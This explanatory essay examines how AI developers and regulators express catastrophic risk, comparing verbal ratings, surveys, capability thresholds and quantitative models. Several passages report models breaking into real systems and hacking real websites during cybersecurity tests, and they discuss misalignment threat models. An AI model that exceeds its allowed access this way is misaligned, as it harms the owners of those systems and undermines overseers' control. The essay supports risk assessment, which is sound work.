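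In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported the change and linked it to recent cybersecurity incidents in which models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic confirmed this in the documentation for its next models, writing that the new rating "reflects our increased uncertainty" after those incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report adds that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low".

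More uncertainty can justify a higher risk estimate. A small probability can rise much further than it can fall, so a wider spread tends to raise the mean. Suppose a developer calls a mean probability below 0.1% "very low" and one between 0.1% and 1% "low". The first row of the table shows what its analysts believe before some worrying incidents, and the other two show what they might believe afterwards.

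| Beliefs about the probability of catastrophe | Median | Mean | 95% quantile | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance that it is 0.01%, 1% chance that it is 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01% | Very low |
| 90% chance that it is 0.01%, 10% chance that it is 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1% | Low |
| Certain that it is 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% | Low |

The label changes in the same way in both cases, but the developer should respond differently. If it holds the beliefs in the second row, it should investigate the incidents, because the findings will move its estimate down to 0.01% or up to 1%. If it holds those in the third row, it has nothing left to find out, and only better safeguards would help. Anthropic's explanation suggests that its position is closer to the second row, which a reader could not tell from the label "low" alone.

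Anthropic became less sure because of the incidents, which are themselves evidence. The Next Web's conclusion that uncertainty raised the rating and new evidence did not is therefore doubtful. Anthropic also seems to have treated uncertainty differently in its two reports. In February it rated the risk from new weapons as low and mentioned the uncertainty separately, while in August it let uncertainty about misalignment change the rating. The two "low" ratings may therefore mean different things.

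The August report also contains the skeleton of a calculation. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected harm that its safeguards fail to prevent, which is an expected loss. It divides the main part of this risk into three: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Each part is a product:

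risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives the factors in words. Its list of claims describes severe, widespread misalignment as "very unlikely" and the company as "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm if it occurs. The product of these factors depends heavily on the numbers assigned to the words. If "very unlikely" means 1% and safeguards would fail to prevent 40% of the harm, the expected harm from this part of the risk is 0.4% of the full harm. If "very unlikely" means 0.01%, the result is 100 times smaller. Both probabilities count as "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale.

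Mowshowitz found a problem in Anthropic's risk ratings. Anthropic rates the overall risk "very low", but separately rates the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing in both ratings, the overall rating should be at least "low". Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the right overall rating, and says the uncertainty alone would justify it.

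### A survey whose lowest answer was "under 50%"

METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument for one of its February ratings, which was that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic reasoned that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Many of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

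The crucial question in the survey of 16 employees was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this answer covers any probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have produced the same reassuring result as if they had all thought it was zero.

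Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer. METR saw no sign that Anthropic strongly pressured anyone, but following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey towards reassuring ones. Employees could also see from the survey's title that its purpose was to decide whether a safety threshold applied. METR doubts that people can judge such things accurately in any case. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

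METR also found that the argument left out a scenario in which AI speeds up research enormously without completely replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but objected that Anthropic's published evidence could not establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. It recorded the two judgements separately, marking "agree" for the rating and "significant issues" for the reasoning behind it, so readers learn more than they would from "very low" alone. METR recommended that future surveys of employees include an answer such as "<1% chance" or let them give any percentage.

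METR's later reviews varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's November 2026 review of the August report's section on automated research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

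### Thresholds for capabilities

A capability threshold is a criterion for what an AI model can do. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is AI progress at twice the 2018 to 2024 rate. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

The best estimate is just below 2, and the top of the range is well above 2. The company could carry on under a rule that used the best estimate, but not under one that used a high quantile. Anthropic decided that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. Part of the dispute may be about what to measure, because Anthropic had clarified in April that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. But even a better measurement would have a range,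 and somebody would have to decide which point in it counts.

Other results have no published limit. Anthropic asked expert teams to work on biological problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that this did not cross the next biological threshold, but asked what number would have. A bank, by contrast, knows in advance how many exceedances will raise its capital requirement.

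OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, which specifies the size of the loss but not its probability.

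Google DeepMind uses language closer to that of risk measures. In its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model reaches the first threshold for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". But the framework doesn't quantify the probability or the loss, and "severe scale" is open to interpretation.

Thresholds like these have two advantages. A developer can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, whereas nobody can observe the deaths it may cause over the next ten years. Staff can also agree in advance what to do if a model crosses a threshold. But as Touzet and colleagues argued, capability is only one input to risk. The same model is more dangerous if it has a billion users rather than a hundred, or if it has no safeguards.

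Developers also have to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This amounts to applying its threshold to a pessimistic estimate. Anthropic appears to have applied its threshold for automated research to an estimate closer to its best one. Neither choice is unreasonable, but a reader comparing the two companies needs to know which kind of estimate each used.

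SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates such frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. In ratings published in December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies scores between 8% and 35%. They found that almost none had set a quantitative risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given number of deaths. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. SaferAI develops quantitative risk models, so it is not neutral about their value, but readers can easily confirm that almost all the frameworks lack quantitative tolerances.

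### From expert estimates to expected damage

SaferAI has tried to show that such numbers are possible. In December 2025, Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett and colleagues published nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks, each covering a particular kind of attacker, target and attack. They divided the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and estimated how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

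They then asked how these quantities would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two tests of hacking skill. Some answers came from human experts in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. Others came from language models playing the part of experts, which made it practical to produce the many estimates required. Each estimate was a range rather than a single figure. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the ranges by drawing a random value for each quantity, calculating the damage, and repeating this many times.

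A small invented example shows what comes out.

| Quantity | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 10 to 40 |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 1% to 25% |
| Damage from a successful attack | $2 million | $0.2 million to $20 million |

Multiplying the four medians gives yearly damage of $20 million. Multiplying the four lowest figures gives $0.1 million, and the four highest give $4 billion. The simulation, which assumes that the quantities are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed, gives a narrower 90% range of about $1 million to $390 million, because the four quantities are rarely all low or all high at once. The mean is about $100 million, and roughly 82% of the simulated figures are below it. A report that gave only the expected annual damage would state the $100 million but omit the range and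 the share of figures below the mean.

Each draw in this example produces an average yearly damage, so the range shows how unsure the experts are about that average. The $390 million is therefore not a 95% VaR, which would also have to reflect how actual damage varies by chance from year to year. To get a quantile of yearly losses, the analyst would have to add a second stage that simulates individual attacks within each draw. Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves separates uncertainty about the average from this year-to-year variation.

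AI's relative effect on expected damage can be estimated more reliably than the total damage. If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the chance of success by half, expected damage triples. The number of groups and the damage per attack are uncertain, but they cancel out of the ratio of damage with AI to damage without it. Such a model is therefore more useful for comparing two AI systems than for predicting next year's losses. However, the ratio's accuracy depends on how well experts judge what a test score means for real attackers, and that judgement is the least tested part of the method.

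Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are very uncertain. Their best argument for publishing them is that critics can point to the exact number they dispute, which they can't do when a risk is described only as "low".

Their models start from attacks that experts already understand. *Dark Speculation* (2025), by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, addresses disasters nobody has thought of yet. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate each story's probability and cost. Decision-makers would then summarise the results. Keeping the groups apart should stop the writers from leaving out stories that seem too unlikely to insure.

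Carpenter and colleagues describe the losses with a Lévy process, in which disasters of random size strike at random times. In the simplest process of this kind, with λ disasters a year on average, the chance of at least one loss above x within T years is

1 − exp(−λT × P(X > x)),

where X is the size of a single loss. If there is one disaster every 20 years on average, and 1% of them kill more than 10,000 people, the chance of such a disaster is 0.5% in 10 years and 1.5% in 30. So the method can fill in a table for any loss and any time horizon. But a Lévy process has a constant rate, and it is hard to believe that the hazard from AI will stay the same for 30 years when the models change every few months. An analyst could let λ vary with time, at the price of having to forecast AI progress as well.

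### What the laws ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Losses | Time horizon | Form of the estimate |
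|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Not specified | Developer's choice |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Not specified | Developer's choice |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Not specified for losses | Score, matrix or probability distribution |

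SB 53 applies to a "foreseeable and material" risk of such a loss but sets no minimum probability. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set their thresholds, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. The law does not specify how far ahead the assessment behind these reports should look.

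New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

The EU code lets a company report a risk as a single word, a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact", a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, or a full distribution. The combined ranges are close to a point on an exceedance curve with its uncertainty, but a company has little reason to provide them when the code also accepts a single word. The code asks companies to forecast capabilities over time, rather than risk. They must estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

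Definitions of "catastrophic" differ widely. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's SB 53, but it would fall short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition and far short of the existential threats in Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic notes this difference and addresses the California definition in separate documents. A "very low" rating for a global catastrophe therefore gives little information about the chance of 50 deaths, which could be many times higher.

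### Would the numbers be spurious?

One exceedance curve would cover all these definitions. A developer could give the probability of more than 50 deaths, more than several thousand, and more than a tenth of humanity, over the next six months and the next few years, with a range for each probability. For losses this rare, the probabilities of exceeding fixed losses would be more informative than a table of deaths by quantile and time horizon, which would be full of zeros and look more reassuring than it should.

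There are serious objections to asking for these numbers. Developers have no record of AI catastrophes to estimate them from. Surveys of "p(doom)" have produced answers that differ by orders of magnitude, and METR doubts that employees can judge even how much AI helps them at work. Journalists would repeat a figure such as 0.3% without its range, and readers could give it more authority than the evidence justifies, much as Bernanke feared they would with the Bank of England's fan charts.

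A developer also has a stake in the estimate it reports. It could choose optimistic inputs for the steps that outsiders know least about, much as a bank can lower its reported risk without becoming safer. Lawyers might advise developers never to publish a substantial probability of mass deaths, in which case they would all report a tiny one. A developer could also protect itself by reporting a range so wide that no event could contradict it, and the survey option that ran from zero to 50% was almost that wide.

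Most of these objections also apply to words. "Very low" is also an estimate made by an interested party without a record behind it, and it is harder to contradict than a number. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such estimates rest on personal judgement, which is equally true when a company uses an adjective. In choosing between words and numbers, the company decides how much of that judgement to show. Numbers have the added risk of false precision, but a range reduces it, and van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduces public trust only slightly.

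It helps to separate what developers can count from what they can only judge. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three in which it hacked real websites. That is about 2 break-ins per 100,000 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. This rate is based on a stated number of cases and has a confidence interval, and a later review could show whether it had gone up or down.

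A developer can't calculate the probability of a global catastrophe from a count of break-ins alone. It would also have to estimate how often a break-in could lead to something worse, and how often its staff would notice in time. For those steps, it can honestly give only a wide range with reasons, and METR or another outside group should give its own range next to the company's. If the two ranges differed, readers could at least see which step the disagreement was about. A single figure without this breakdown would deserve the sceptics' criticism, and regulators would be wrong to use it as a limit, as they do with a bank's value at risk (VaR).

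Developers could start by adding numbers to the comparisons they already make in words. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", it could have said whether its central estimate had changed and how far the upper end of its range had moved, even if only to the nearest factor of ten.
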